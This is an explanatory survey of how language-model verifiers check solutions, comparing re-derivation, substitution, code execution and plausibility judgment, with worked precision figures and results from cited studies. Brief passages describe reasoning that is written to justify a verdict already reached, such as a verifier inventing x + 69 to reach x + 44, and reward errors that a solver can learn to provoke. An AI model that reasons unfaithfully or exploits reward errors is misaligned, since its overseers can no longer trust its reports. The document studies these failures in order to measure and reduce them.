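# Checking AI Solutions by Re-deriving Results or by Judging Plausibility: Which Works Better, and on Which Tasks

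## What separates re-deriving a result from judging how plausible it looks?

A verifier is a model or program that decides whether a solution to a problem is correct. Language models now write programs, answers to factual questions and solutions to mathematics problems faster than people can read them, so verifiers do much of the checking, and many verifiers are language models themselves. Such a verifier can work out the results in a solution again, or it can read the solution and judge whether it looks right. An observer can easily mistake one method for the other.

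*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a solution to a word problem about bandages contained the step (x − 16 + 100) − 25 = x + 44. The verifier, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, had to find the first wrong step, if there was one. It accepted this step, writing x − 16 + 100 − 25 = x + 69 − 25 = x + 44 and then that there was no error. But −16 + 100 is 84, and 84 − 25 is 59, so the step should end in x + 59.

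The verifier's working looks like a recalculation, and its last step, 69 − 25 = 44, is correct. The step before it is wrong, but it produces exactly the 69 needed to reach 44. Nobody can tell from the text alone how the model got there, but most likely it started with 44 and chose 69 to fit. Zhou and colleagues interpret the working as a justification for a verdict already reached. They also managed to reverse such verdicts by altering the model's internal state.

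### What verifiers are for

The simplest use of a verifier is to measure what share of a model's answers are right. A verifier can also help choose among solutions. A solver, the model that writes the solutions, can produce dozens of candidates for one problem, and the verifier then ranks them or discards those it judges wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Cobbe and colleagues with showing in 2021 that this improves results on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

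In training, the verifier's verdict serves as a reward. The model attempts a problem, the verifier returns 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in such rewards. They note that training amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong solutions, so a mistake that would otherwise affect only one grade can teach the model to keep making the same error.

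Verifiers are usually named for what they consist of or what they score. A symbolic verifier is a program such as a unit test or a proof checker, and a learned verifier is a trained model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes outcome verifiers as ranking whole solutions and process supervision as scoring each intermediate step. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict. These names don't specify how a language model reaches its verdict. For example, Qwen3-8B was acting as a generative verifier and scoring each step when it wrongly accepted x + 44.

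### The two ends and the middle

Re-deriving a result means obtaining a step or an answer again without assuming the candidate's result is correct, then comparing the two. If a verifier used the candidate's 44 to get its own 69, for example, it re-derived nothing, however much algebra it wrote. Judging plausibility means deciding whether a result is right from how the text reads (its fluency, form and familiarity), without obtaining any result again.

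Most verifiers fall between these two extremes. The one in *ODSA* (2026) is close to pure re-derivation. It receives a problem and a proposed final answer, and is instructed to try to refute the answer and, if every attempt fails, to solve the problem itself before accepting. Because it sees no supporting work, it can judge little besides the answer for plausibility. Seeing the answer could still bias the verifier's own solution towards it, and only solving the problem before seeing the answer would rule this out.

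Reading a solution step by step falls between re-deriving it and judging its plausibility. One baseline in *AgentV-RL* (2026) has the verifier inspect every step, with the instruction "do not re-solve unless a single local derivation is trivially needed". The verifier is told to check that each algebraic move is legal, substitute proposed roots mentally, look at edge cases and confirm that the conclusion agrees with the steps. Substituting a root is a small re-derivation, because it produces a number that the solution may never have stated. Comparing the conclusion with earlier steps only tests whether the solution is internally consistent, so a solution that carries one wrong number through to the end will pass. *The Validation Gap* (2025) attributes error detection in several small models partly to this kind of comparison, between the digits of an intermediate result and those of the final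 answer.

A verifier's instructions do not determine how much it re-derives. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without reference answers, and saw in case studies that the verifiers tended to write their own solutions for comparison. These were often wrong when the problems were hard. Among the correct solutions that verifiers rejected in the hard group, 39.1% came with a mistake in the verifier's own solution. An experiment may therefore label a condition "judging" when the model is actually re-deriving. Re-deriving can also miss a shared error, where the solver and verifier make the same mistake and agree on a wrong answer.

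### Why written working proves little

Reading what a generative verifier writes before its verdict does not settle whether it re-derived the result or judged its plausibility. In the bandage example, the written calculation was false. A written calculation can also be true but have no bearing on the conclusion. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports an audit of 100 transcripts in which a model eliminated candidates line by line. The model repeatedly eliminated candidates that matched according to its own arithmetic. In the 390 elimination lines of the most common type, the arithmetic was always right, but the conclusion was correct in only 34.9%.

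In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They made small changes to the numbers in the model's earlier reasoning and asked it to answer from the altered text. In one example, the reasoning went on to a correct self-check, but the model's answer didn't reflect the check and was wrong. In another, the answer matched the self-check and was correct. They also scored each step by how much altering it shifted the model's confidence in its final answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. By this measure, over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a frontier-scale model, wrote on the MATH problem set had almost no effect.

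In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activations to estimate when it had settled on an answer. In 314 solutions where the model kept deliberating in writing after that point, the settled answer never changed during the later steps. This is partly true by construction, because they selected those steps for how little the estimate moved. Their stronger evidence is that replacing the text of such steps left final accuracy essentially unchanged. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, averaged over eight models, more than 90% of the reflections in long reasoning kept the existing answer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a genuine recalculation of a correct answer would also confirm it.

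All of these results come from models solving problems, and a model checking someone else's text may behave differently. The closest evidence on judges concerns summaries. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) kept pairs of summaries the same and changed only the labels, such as whether a language model or an older extraction program had supposedly written each one. The judges' preferences and written explanations both changed with the labels.

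A verifier that writes only "correct" hasn't necessarily skipped the calculation either, since a model can compute a value internally without writing it down. The verifier's behaviour is better evidence than its text. An experimenter can hide the candidate's result and see whether the verifier arrives at the right value, or plant a wrong result and see whether the verifier reports the right one. Handing the calculation to an outside program also works, since the program keeps a record of what ran.

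### Measuring a verifier

Two rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects. The true acceptance rate, *t*, is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and the false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It depends on both rates and on *a*, the solver's own accuracy:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

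In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) subtract *a* from this and call the difference verifier gain. It estimates how much accuracy rises if one keeps sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one, instead of taking the solver's first attempt.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates (*t* = 0.9) and 40% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.4). Of 1,000 candidates, the verifier accepts 540 of the 600 correct ones and 160 of the 400 wrong ones. Its precision is 540/700, or 0.77, a gain of 17 points over the solver's accuracy. Lowering *f* to 0.1 would let only 40 wrong candidates through, raising precision to 0.93 and the gain to 33 points. Raising *t* to 1 while leaving *f* at 0.4 would raise the gain to only 19 points.

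| True acceptance | False acceptance | Share of verdicts that are right | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 17 points |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 33 points |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 19 points |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 17 points |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 points |

For a given solver, precision depends only on the ratio of *f* to *t*. Halving both rates, to *t* = 0.45 and *f* = 0.20, keeps the 17-point gain, although the verifier then rejects more than half of the correct solutions and needs twice as many samples for each acceptance. Its verdicts are right 59% of the time, slightly less often than if it accepted everything, which would produce no gain. Lu and colleagues therefore advise against ranking verifiers by accuracy.

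This gain is an upper bound, and the actual gain can be much smaller. Suppose the solver always succeeds on half of the problems and succeeds one time in five on the rest, which is still 60% overall. If the verifier accepts correct solutions at a rate of 0.9 and wrong ones at 0.4, resampling until acceptance gives a right answer every time on the easy half but only 36% of the time on the hard half. The average is 68%, a gain of 8 points instead of 17. The pooled formula overstates the gain because more candidates are accepted on easy problems, so those problems count for more. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues avoid this by computing the share of correct solutions among those accepted for each problem and then averaging over problems. Two papers can therefore report different gains from identical verdicts if one pools all candidates and the other averages by problem.

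Other uses call for other summaries. For training, Gupta and Joshi show that when errors strike at random the learning signal shrinks by the factor *t* − *f*. That is 0.5 for the verifier with rates of 0.9 and 0.4, and only 0.25 for the one that halves both, despite their equal gain. (Errors that the solver can learn to provoke do not obey this rule and can do far more damage.)

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider the case where experts must read every candidate the verifier accepts. They count the accepted candidates per correct solution found, which is 1 divided by precision. If 2% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 40% of incorrect ones, experts read about 23 candidates for each correct solution. If it accepts only 10% of incorrect ones, they read about 6. Accuracy would be useless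 here, because a verifier that rejected everything would score 98%.

Papers differ on what counts as a false positive. Nie and colleagues treat valid solutions as the positive class, so a false positive is a wrong solution that the checker accepted. *To Err Is Human* (2025), on mistakes in published AI papers, and *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) treat errors as the positive class, so a false positive is sound material that the checker flagged. In the worked case, the first verifier rejects 300 candidates, 240 of them wrong, so its precision is 0.80 if errors are the positive class and 0.77 if valid solutions are.

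Papers also differ on what makes a solution correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Lu and colleagues judge a solution by its final answer or, for puzzles, by the rules of the task. Their scoring therefore penalizes a verifier that reads closely and rejects a right answer because of flawed steps, but not one that re-derives only the answer and accepts it. Step-level tests like the one behind the bandage example are stricter about wrong solutions, since a rejection counts only if the verifier identifies the faulty step.

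### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experiment comparing re-derivation with plausibility judgment should change only the checking method and keep at least five other things the same.

1. The model. *Variation in Verification* found that models which solve problems better generally verify better too, with the clearest relationship on problems of medium difficulty. A strong model that re-derives and a weak one that reads differ in more than method.
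2. The amount of computation. Re-derivation usually takes more text, and extra computation can help by itself. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of four verdicts from Qwen3-8B instead of a single one, its combined score for catching errors and passing correct solutions rose from 69.9 to 72.2 out of 100, at about four times the computation. A re-deriving verifier should therefore face one that spends the same budget on repeated reading. Comparing each method at its natural cost is legitimate as well, but it answers a question about value for money.
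3. Access to tools. If only the re-deriving verifier can run code, the result partly measures the reliability of the code interpreter.
4. Access to a reference answer. The step-by-step prompt in *AgentV-RL* supplies an expected answer. A verifier that has one can often reject a candidate by comparing two numbers, which is neither re-derivation nor a judgement of plausibility.
5. The mix of candidates. In *Variation in Verification*, one and the same verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the weak solver Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Put into the worked case, with the solver's accuracy and the true acceptance rate unchanged, the first figure gives a gain of 21 points and the second a gain of 2. The proportion of correct candidates matters as well, since precision depends on it directly.

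The experimenter also has to confirm that the model behaved differently in the two conditions. A model told to read a solution may solve the problem anyway, and one told to recalculate may produce another case like x + 69. Planting errors or hiding results is therefore a better check than relying on the wording of the instructions.

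## How does a verifier re-derive a result?

A verifier can re-derive a result by redoing a single step, solving the whole problem again, testing the final answer against the problem's conditions, or passing the calculations to a program. These procedures differ in how much of the candidate solution the verifier sees and how much of the work it repeats, and each catches some errors that others miss.

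### Redoing one step

*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) described an early way of redoing steps with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time. A language model checks each step of a solution in four separate calls.

1. Given the problem and the solution up to and including the step, the model describes in one sentence what the step does, without copying it.
2. The model picks out the earlier steps and the facts in the problem that the step relies on.
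3. Given only that description and those facts, the model carries out the step itself.
4. The model compares its own result with the original step and reports whether it supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

The third call makes this a re-derivation, because the model is not shown the result it is checking. In the worked example, the problem is to find the area inside the curve formed by the complex numbers z for which the real part of 1/z is 1/6. Writing z as x + yi, the candidate solution correctly reaches 6x = x² + y², but then makes a mistake in completing the square and gets (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4, a circle of radius 3/2. In the first call, the model described this step as completing the square to put the equation in the standard form of a circle, without stating the result. In the third call, it used that description and 6x = x² + y² to obtain (x −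 3)² + y² = 9, a circle of radius 3. This equation is correct, so the area is 9π, not 9π/4.

In its written working, the model added and subtracted 9 on both sides, which changes nothing, and then stated the correct equation. Its independent result is still evidence against the original step, even though the working was muddled.

A pass means that the step follows from the earlier material it relies on, unless the model has repeated the original mistake. It says nothing about whether that earlier material is correct. The next step in the example reads off the centre and radius of the wrong circle, and it would pass. This is deliberate, since one failed check is enough to cast doubt on a solution. Miao and colleagues combine the checks into a score between 0 and 1, where *c* is the number of contradicted steps and *u* the number of steps with an unrelated comparison:

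$$w = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\,c + 0.3u}}$$

A solution with no failed checks scores 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54, and a second lowers it to 0.24. Supported steps add nothing, so a solution gains no credit for length. Accepting only high-scoring solutions raised the share of correct ones from 67.5% to 76.5% on GSM8K, from 59.4% to 82.2% on the multiple-choice set MathQA, and from 34.6% to 50.8% on MATH. However, stricter thresholds also rejected more correct solutions.

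Miao and colleagues compared several prompts for GPT-3.5 on 100 MathQA questions to test whether redoing a step works better than asking about it directly. They scored each prompt by averaging the share of correct solutions that the model accepted and the share of wrong solutions that it rejected, so random guessing would score 50%.

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Judges the whole solution at once | 55.0% |
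| Judges each step, given the problem and all earlier steps | 57.2% |
| Judges each step, given only the relevant information | 63.1% |
| The same, with a worked example of a check | 64.2% |
| Redoes each step from the relevant information and compares | 66.7% |

The last three rows give the fairest comparison, because they all use the selected information. In those rows, redoing the step adds 2.5 to 3.6 points. Narrowing the information appears to matter more, adding 5.9 points, although that prompt also listed kinds of error to look for. Redoing a step also requires an extra call, and with only 100 questions a difference of three points could be chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for re-derivation, and it used a model that is now very old. GPT-3.5 was close to useless when asked about whole solutions. According to earlier results that Miao and colleagues cite, it accepted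 98% of both correct and wrong solutions on GSM8K and all of them on MATH, so its verifier gain was zero.

Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026), in *Solver Agent*, use a related check for long calculations in theoretical physics. Their solver writes each step into a permanent record and lists the earlier entries that the step depends on. A verifier receives only the step and those entries. It restates the claim, examines whether the entries support it, and tries to reach the claim by another route or test it on special cases. This verifier does see the result, so it could work towards it, as Qwen3-8B probably did with the bandages. But seeing the step also lets it choose a different method, which makes it less likely to repeat the solver's mistake. The solver decides which steps are important enough to check, so a step that it treats as routine isn't checked until a later review of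 the whole solution.

Testing a special case can take very little work. The point (3, 0) lies on the wrong circle in the earlier example, but putting it into 6x = x² + y² gives 18 on one side and 9 on the other. Testing the origin would have missed the error, because it satisfies both the right equation and the wrong one. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark that draws on theoretical physics research, has a rule in its own quality checks that a numerical case can disprove a general claim but cannot prove it.

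### Solving the whole problem again

In blind re-solving, the verifier solves the problem without using the candidate's steps. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models bid to write, check or revise a solution. One of its three checking prompts uses blind re-solving and gives the verifier only the problem and the claimed final answer. The prompt states that the verifier has not seen the derivation and instructs it to solve the problem from scratch, showing its work. The verifier then scores the claimed answer 1 if it matches its own or is mathematically equivalent. Otherwise, it gives a score of 0 and states both answers.

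The other two prompts include the full solution. One tells the verifier to recalculate the core steps and compare its logic with the candidate's. The other tells it to assume the solution contains an error and find the first wrong step. Gemp and colleagues say the blind prompt breaks the "reading anchor", the influence of an argument the verifier has already read. The blind prompt leaves out the argument but still shows the answer before the instruction to solve.

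The verifier in *ODSA* also sees the answer first, and when it accepts, it must reply with the single word "VERIFIED". The reply doesn't show what answer the verifier obtained, or whether it obtained one. Gemp and colleagues require the verifier to state its own answer, so there is at least an answer to compare. *PHYRD* has the strictest arrangement. Its solver sees only the problem statement, and its attempt then goes to a review together with the reference solution. A disagreement with the reference does not automatically count against the solver, since the problem's wording may be ambiguous or the reference may be wrong.

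A pass guarantees only that the verifier and the solver reached the same answer. If the verifier compares answers accurately, its true acceptance rate is how often it solves the problems that the solver got right. Its false acceptance rate is how often, on the problems that the solver got wrong, it reaches the same wrong answer.

Suppose a solver answers 60% of problems correctly, and a verifier correctly solves 80% of the problems the solver got right. If the verifier repeats the solver's wrong answer on 10% of the remaining problems, precision (the share of matching answers that are correct) is 0.92, which is 32 points above the solver's accuracy. If it repeats the wrong answer on 79% of them, precision is 0.60, about the same as the solver's accuracy.

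The second figure comes from an experiment in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then answered again without seeing their first attempt. When the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Compatible answers need not be identical, and each model was checking itself, so this is probably close to the worst case. Question format also matters, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

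A different model should share fewer errors with the solver, but it also has to be good enough to re-derive the result. Miao and colleagues used their step checks to choose between two GPT-4 solutions to each problem. On the easy GSM8K problems, using GPT-3.5 as the checker raised accuracy by 1.0 point over majority voting, while using GPT-4 to check its own solutions lowered it by 0.2. On the harder MATH problems, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 3.4 points and GPT-3.5 by 1.0.

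### Putting the answer back into the problem

In substitution, the verifier tests whether the final answer meets the conditions in the problem, without checking the candidate's steps or solving the problem again. This can be much easier than blind re-solving, which is as hard as the original task.

*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) includes a reusable instruction for agents to check solutions by substitution, with √(x + 6) = x as its example. Squaring both sides gives x² = x + 6, which has the solutions 3 and −2. Substituting 3 into the original equation gives √9 = 3, which is true, but substituting −2 gives √4 = −2, which is false because √4 is 2. Squaring introduced −2 as an extra solution, and substitution rules it out.

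An answer that passes satisfies every condition the verifier tested. For some problems, such as finding any factor of a large number or completing a sudoku grid, an answer that meets all the conditions is correct however the solver found it.

Substitution can catch an incorrect solution, such as the −2 above, but it cannot show that a solution is missing. Suppose a problem asks for every x such that x² = 4x. A solver divides both sides by x and answers x = 4, which passes substitution because both sides equal 16. The solver has missed x = 0, because dividing by x is valid only when x is not 0. To find the missing solution, the verifier has to consider all values of x, for instance by rewriting the equation as x(x − 4) = 0 and noting that a product is zero only when one of its factors is.

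Substituting an answer back into the problem also can't show that it is the largest or smallest possible value. Suppose the task is to find the largest value of x(10 − x) and the solver answers 24. The verifier can confirm that x = 4 gives 24, but it would have to look further to find that x = 5 gives 25. Problems about counting arrangements usually have no equation to put the answer into, so the verifier has to count again.

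*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs substitution with a check that works forward from the problem. A language model first plans tests of the answer, such as substituting it into equations or checking its range, using only the problem and the answer. If the answer passes, the model goes through the solution's main claims in order and checks whether each follows from the problem and the earlier claims. If the problem requires all solutions, a complete count or a global maximum, that requirement becomes one of the claims. The system accepts a solution only if the same version passes both checks, so a revised solution must pass both again.

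On 170 competition problems, averaged over seven model settings, this method beat the strongest published method it was tested against by 13.5 percentage points, and it also beat either direction alone. These figures are for final answers after rounds of checking and revision, with mathematical software available, so they don't show how accurate the individual verdicts were.

*AgentV-RL* uses "backward" checking in a different sense. Its backward verifier starts from the final result and traces the argument back to see whether the problem and established facts justify that result. The verifier examines the argument in a different order, but does not have to substitute anything.

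A variant from 2022, which Miao and colleagues attribute to Weng and colleagues, hides one of the numbers in the problem and has the model recover it from the answer. If three boxes cost $4 each, for a total of $12, the verifier hides the 3 and works it out from the 12. This works only when the answer determines the hidden number. For example, the verifier can't recover 17 if it knows only that dividing the number by 5 left a remainder of 2.

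An answer about an image can rarely be checked by substituting it into an equation, but Jin and colleagues tried to build an equivalent check. When a model's accepted answer disagreed with its second attempt, they reduced the disagreement to the smallest visible difference between the two answers. A fresh call to the model then examined the image for that difference alone, without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones, so the check was selective but left about three quarters of the wrong acceptances in place.

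### Running the calculations

A program can do the arithmetic more reliably than a language model, but first something has to turn the written solution into code. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this in two stages. The model first reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. Then it reads the solution and rewrites it as a series of labelled steps. The solution stays hidden in the first stage because a model that had seen it might leave out a constraint that the solution breaks. On 150 simple planning tasks, separating the stages raised the success rate from 88% to 95%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, it added one correct answer.

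A COMPUTE step contains an expression, such as x = 2 × 15, and the value the solution claims for x. The program evaluates the expression from the values established so far and compares the result with the claim, without using a language model. If the solution claims 35, the step fails.

A DEDUCE step contains premises, a conclusion and the name of a rule, such as transitivity (if x = y and y = z, then x = z). A language model checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises by that rule. Inferences that fit none of the listed rules go into a catch-all category. Other steps introduce assumptions or state the final conclusion, and a language model audits those too. The program also confirms that no step depends on a later one. After every step, the program tests any lasting constraint that the model could write as a formula, for example that a robot never enters a forbidden square.

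When a COMPUTE step passes, the expression has the stated value, given the values before it. This guarantee is firmer than a language model's recalculation can give, but it covers only the expression's value. A language model wrote the expression, so it may not match the solution, and even an expression that matches may be the wrong one for the problem.

Zhong and colleagues measured what execution contributes by replacing the mechanical checks of calculations and constraints with audits by the same language model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after up to five rounds of checking and repair. The last column shows the share of calculation checks in the full system that the program performed instead of the language model.

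| Task | With execution | Language-model audits only | Calculation checks run by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.7% |
| Robot planning, small grid | 98 | 99 | 62.3% |
| Robot planning, medium grid | 91 | 84 | 66.0% |
| Robot planning, large grid | 82 | 77 | 71.2% |
| Family relationships in stories | 69.4 | 67.9 | 2.8% |

Execution did better on four of the five tasks. But the AIME difference is two problems out of 30, and each planning row is based on 100 trials, so any single difference could be due to chance. The last column shows how much the method depends on the task. The stories about family relationships involved almost nothing to calculate, so in practice a language model checked the deductions one at a time. Even on AIME, a program handled only 10.8% of the constraint checks.

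Zhong and colleagues also tested the verifier without the repair loop, on grade-school problems from ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with the first wrong step marked. The verifier accepted 9.7% of wrong solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. With a solver that is right 60% of the time, about 93% of the accepted solutions would be correct, a gain of 33 points. The test does not separate the program's contribution from that of the language-model audits. Proof assistants such as Lean can also check deductions mechanically, once someone has translated the whole argument into a formal language.

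### Correct steps that answer the wrong question

Suppose a problem asks how much three $40 shirts cost at 25% off. A solution calculates 40 × 0.25 = 10, then 3 × 10 = 30, and gives $30 as the answer. Both calculations are correct, but $30 is the amount saved, and the shirts cost $90.

Executing the two expressions confirms them both, and redoing the steps does no better. In Miao and colleagues' procedure, the first call would probably describe the second step as multiplying the discount per shirt by three, and the third call would get 30 again. The description of what to calculate comes from the candidate's step, so if that step calculates the wrong quantity, the check will too.

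Zhong and colleagues add a final audit because correct steps do not guarantee a correct conclusion. A language model receives the problem's facts and constraints along with all the established claims, takes the claims as true, and decides whether the conclusion follows. It might well notice that a saving is not a price, but this step again relies on a model's judgement and executes nothing. Morgensztern and colleagues' review of the whole solution goes somewhat further. Their verifier works back from the answer to the problem statement, looks for missing steps, and recalculates key quantities with its own software. They still caution that an accepted verdict is not a machine-checked certificate of truth.

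Blind re-solving would easily expose the shirt error, because a verifier that starts from the problem gets $90. Substitution would too, because $30 for three shirts is $10 each, which is 75% off. Both procedures take the question to be answered from the problem instead of the solution. But they will accept a right answer reached through faulty reasoning, which a check of each step can reject. If the solver divides x² = 4x by x and loses the root x = 0, substitution misses the error, while blind re-solving catches it unless the verifier also divides by x. A verifier that combines checks therefore gains most when one starts from the problem and another goes through the steps.

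### Tools that test a claim and tools that fetch evidence

Many verifiers now use software tools, but using tools does not necessarily mean re-deriving a result. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews language-model judges that carry out checks before reaching a verdict. It distinguishes four roles for tools, and one judge may combine several.

- Operational verification tests a claim by running code, a solver or another checking program. The result may be a failed check or a counterexample.
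- Knowledge expansion retrieves facts that the judge may not know, for example from the web or a collection of legal documents.
- Evidence access makes existing material easier to inspect, for example by searching a log, querying a table or enlarging part of an image.
- Trace-based judgement bases the verdict on a record of interaction, such as the history of an agent's actions on a screen or the behaviour of a running application.

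VeryTrace's executed steps serve as operational verification. Retrieval and evidence access supply material, but the language model must still decide what it implies. This material can be decisive, as when a reliable source gives a different date from the one claimed. Looking up the date also obtains it again without relying on the candidate, though the judge has to find the right passage and read it correctly. Interaction can serve either purpose. A judge that clicks a button in an application to see whether it works is testing a claim, while one that reads a log of earlier clicks is only inspecting evidence.

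A judge can use a Python interpreter to test a claim, for example by evaluating 2 × 15 and comparing the result with the solution's value. It can also use the interpreter only to display evidence, such as by printing a spreadsheet to read. So a report that a judge "used code" doesn't show whether the code tested anything. In a sample of 34 tool-using judges, You and colleagues found that code execution and search were the tools most commonly available.

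A real test can still lead to a wrong verdict. You et al. list several causes, including checking the wrong claim and misinterpreting a tool's output. The room for misinterpretation depends on whether the tool's output or a language model determines the verdict. Zou et al. treat the output of their mathematical software as evidence, and a language model decides whether the answer passes. In Zhong et al.'s system, a mismatch in a COMPUTE step fails the solution automatically. A language model cannot overrule that result, but it may already have removed the error when it translated the solution into code.

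## What does a verifier respond to when it only reads a solution?

Critics often say that verifiers that read a solution without re-deriving anything judge its fluency. This criticism combines two claims that experiments can test separately. If a verifier favors polished text, rewording a solution without changing its reasoning should change the score. If it misses faulty logic, breaking the reasoning without changing the style should leave the score the same. A verifier can have either fault without the other, and the remedies differ. Rewriting every solution in the same plain style before checking it would counter a bias toward polish, but it wouldn't help a verifier detect faulty logic.

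### Rewording a solution or breaking its logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested both claims on two process reward models, which score each step of a solution without writing out any reasoning. They used GPT-4o to alter ProcessBench solutions, or their questions, in eight ways and to check that each alteration had worked as intended. People reviewed the cases where the score moved by more than 0.5. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first four alterations leave the reasoning intact, so the score should hardly move. The other four break the reasoning or its link to the question, so the score should fall sharply.

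| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Statements reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
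| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Wording had little effect on either model's scores. Changed numbers had the largest effect on both, as when the question put Jeff's work 8 miles away and the solution still had him walking 3 miles each way. Yet the Qwen model's score fell by only 0.32 on average when the same kind of solution appeared under a question about the length of a rope, a far more obvious mismatch. The Skywork model's score barely changed when a solution introduced the assumption that two numbers were both greater than 20.

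Individual results vary widely around these averages. The Qwen model's penalty for an added assumption ranged from almost none to the full amount. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as the model that reliably catches swapped questions, but they report a larger average drop for Qwen, so it is unclear which model handles that fault better. The two clearly have different weaknesses, though.

Tiwari and colleagues' figures show that process reward models were insensitive to certain logical faults, which is a narrower finding than their conclusion that the models work mainly as fluency detectors. A fluency detector should respond to wording, and these models hardly did. However, GPT-4o's rewordings were presumably all fluent, so the test doesn't show whether clumsy prose would have lowered the scores. Style does sway verdicts in some other settings, such as the judging of software patches,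 and some judges have preferred wrong programs to right ones.

A verifier can accept too much even if it doesn't favour polished solutions. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to training data. Even a failed solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error, so correct steps can outnumber wrong ones in the data. A model trained on this data becomes biased towards accepting steps, including wrong ones that look plausible.

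### Replacing one step

General language models do better when the fault is in a single step. For *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions to competition-style problems. Human annotators had approved every step of these solutions. A language model then rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that the step kept its style but no longer followed from the earlier ones. Three judges had two tasks. In the first, they saw the earlier steps and had to decide whether the next one followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and had to name the faulty step, if there was one. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

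| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: replaced steps rejected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step: original steps rejected | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: altered solutions rejected | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: original solutions rejected | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Whole solution: exact faulty step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

When the judges knew which step to examine, they accepted between 5% and 17% of the replaced steps. When they read whole solutions, they rejected 40% to 55% of those in which people had approved every step. These results make it unlikely that judges accept anything well written. For a solver that is right 60% of the time, o4-mini's rates on whole solutions would still give a verifier gain of 34 points, but o4-mini would reject two in five correct solutions.

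Mathematical symbols made up an average of 14% of the text in the replaced steps that o4-mini missed, compared with 24% in those it caught. Words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute" were common in the steps it missed, while fractions, roots and sums were common in those it caught. It rejected 93% of the steps in which only a number had changed, but 81% of those that had been moderately rewritten, a group of only 37 steps. These results fit the idea that o4-mini recalculates when a step contains something to calculate, and otherwise relies on whether the step sounds reasonable.

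Recalculation would not have caught every replaced number either. In one of Mittal and Arike's illustrations, "5! = 120" becomes "4! = 24". The new equation is true, and using it is an error only because the solution needs 5!. To catch this, a judge has to know what the step is for, as in the shirt problem, where the discount was calculated correctly but wasn't the price.

Mittal and Arike also looked at what o4-mini wrote. When it accepted a flawed step, it used phrases such as "directly follows" and "a valid next step", and when it caught one, it wrote that the step "does not follow" or contradicts what came before. They take the accepting phrases as a sign that the judge fell back on plausibility. But a judge would probably use similar phrases when correctly accepting a step, so comparing wrongful acceptances with correct ones would be more informative than comparing acceptances with rejections.

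Some of the accepted steps may have been valid, since the quality of the rewriting varied. But all three judges caught 79.8% of the replaced steps, so most of the faults were real.

### Filling in what is missing

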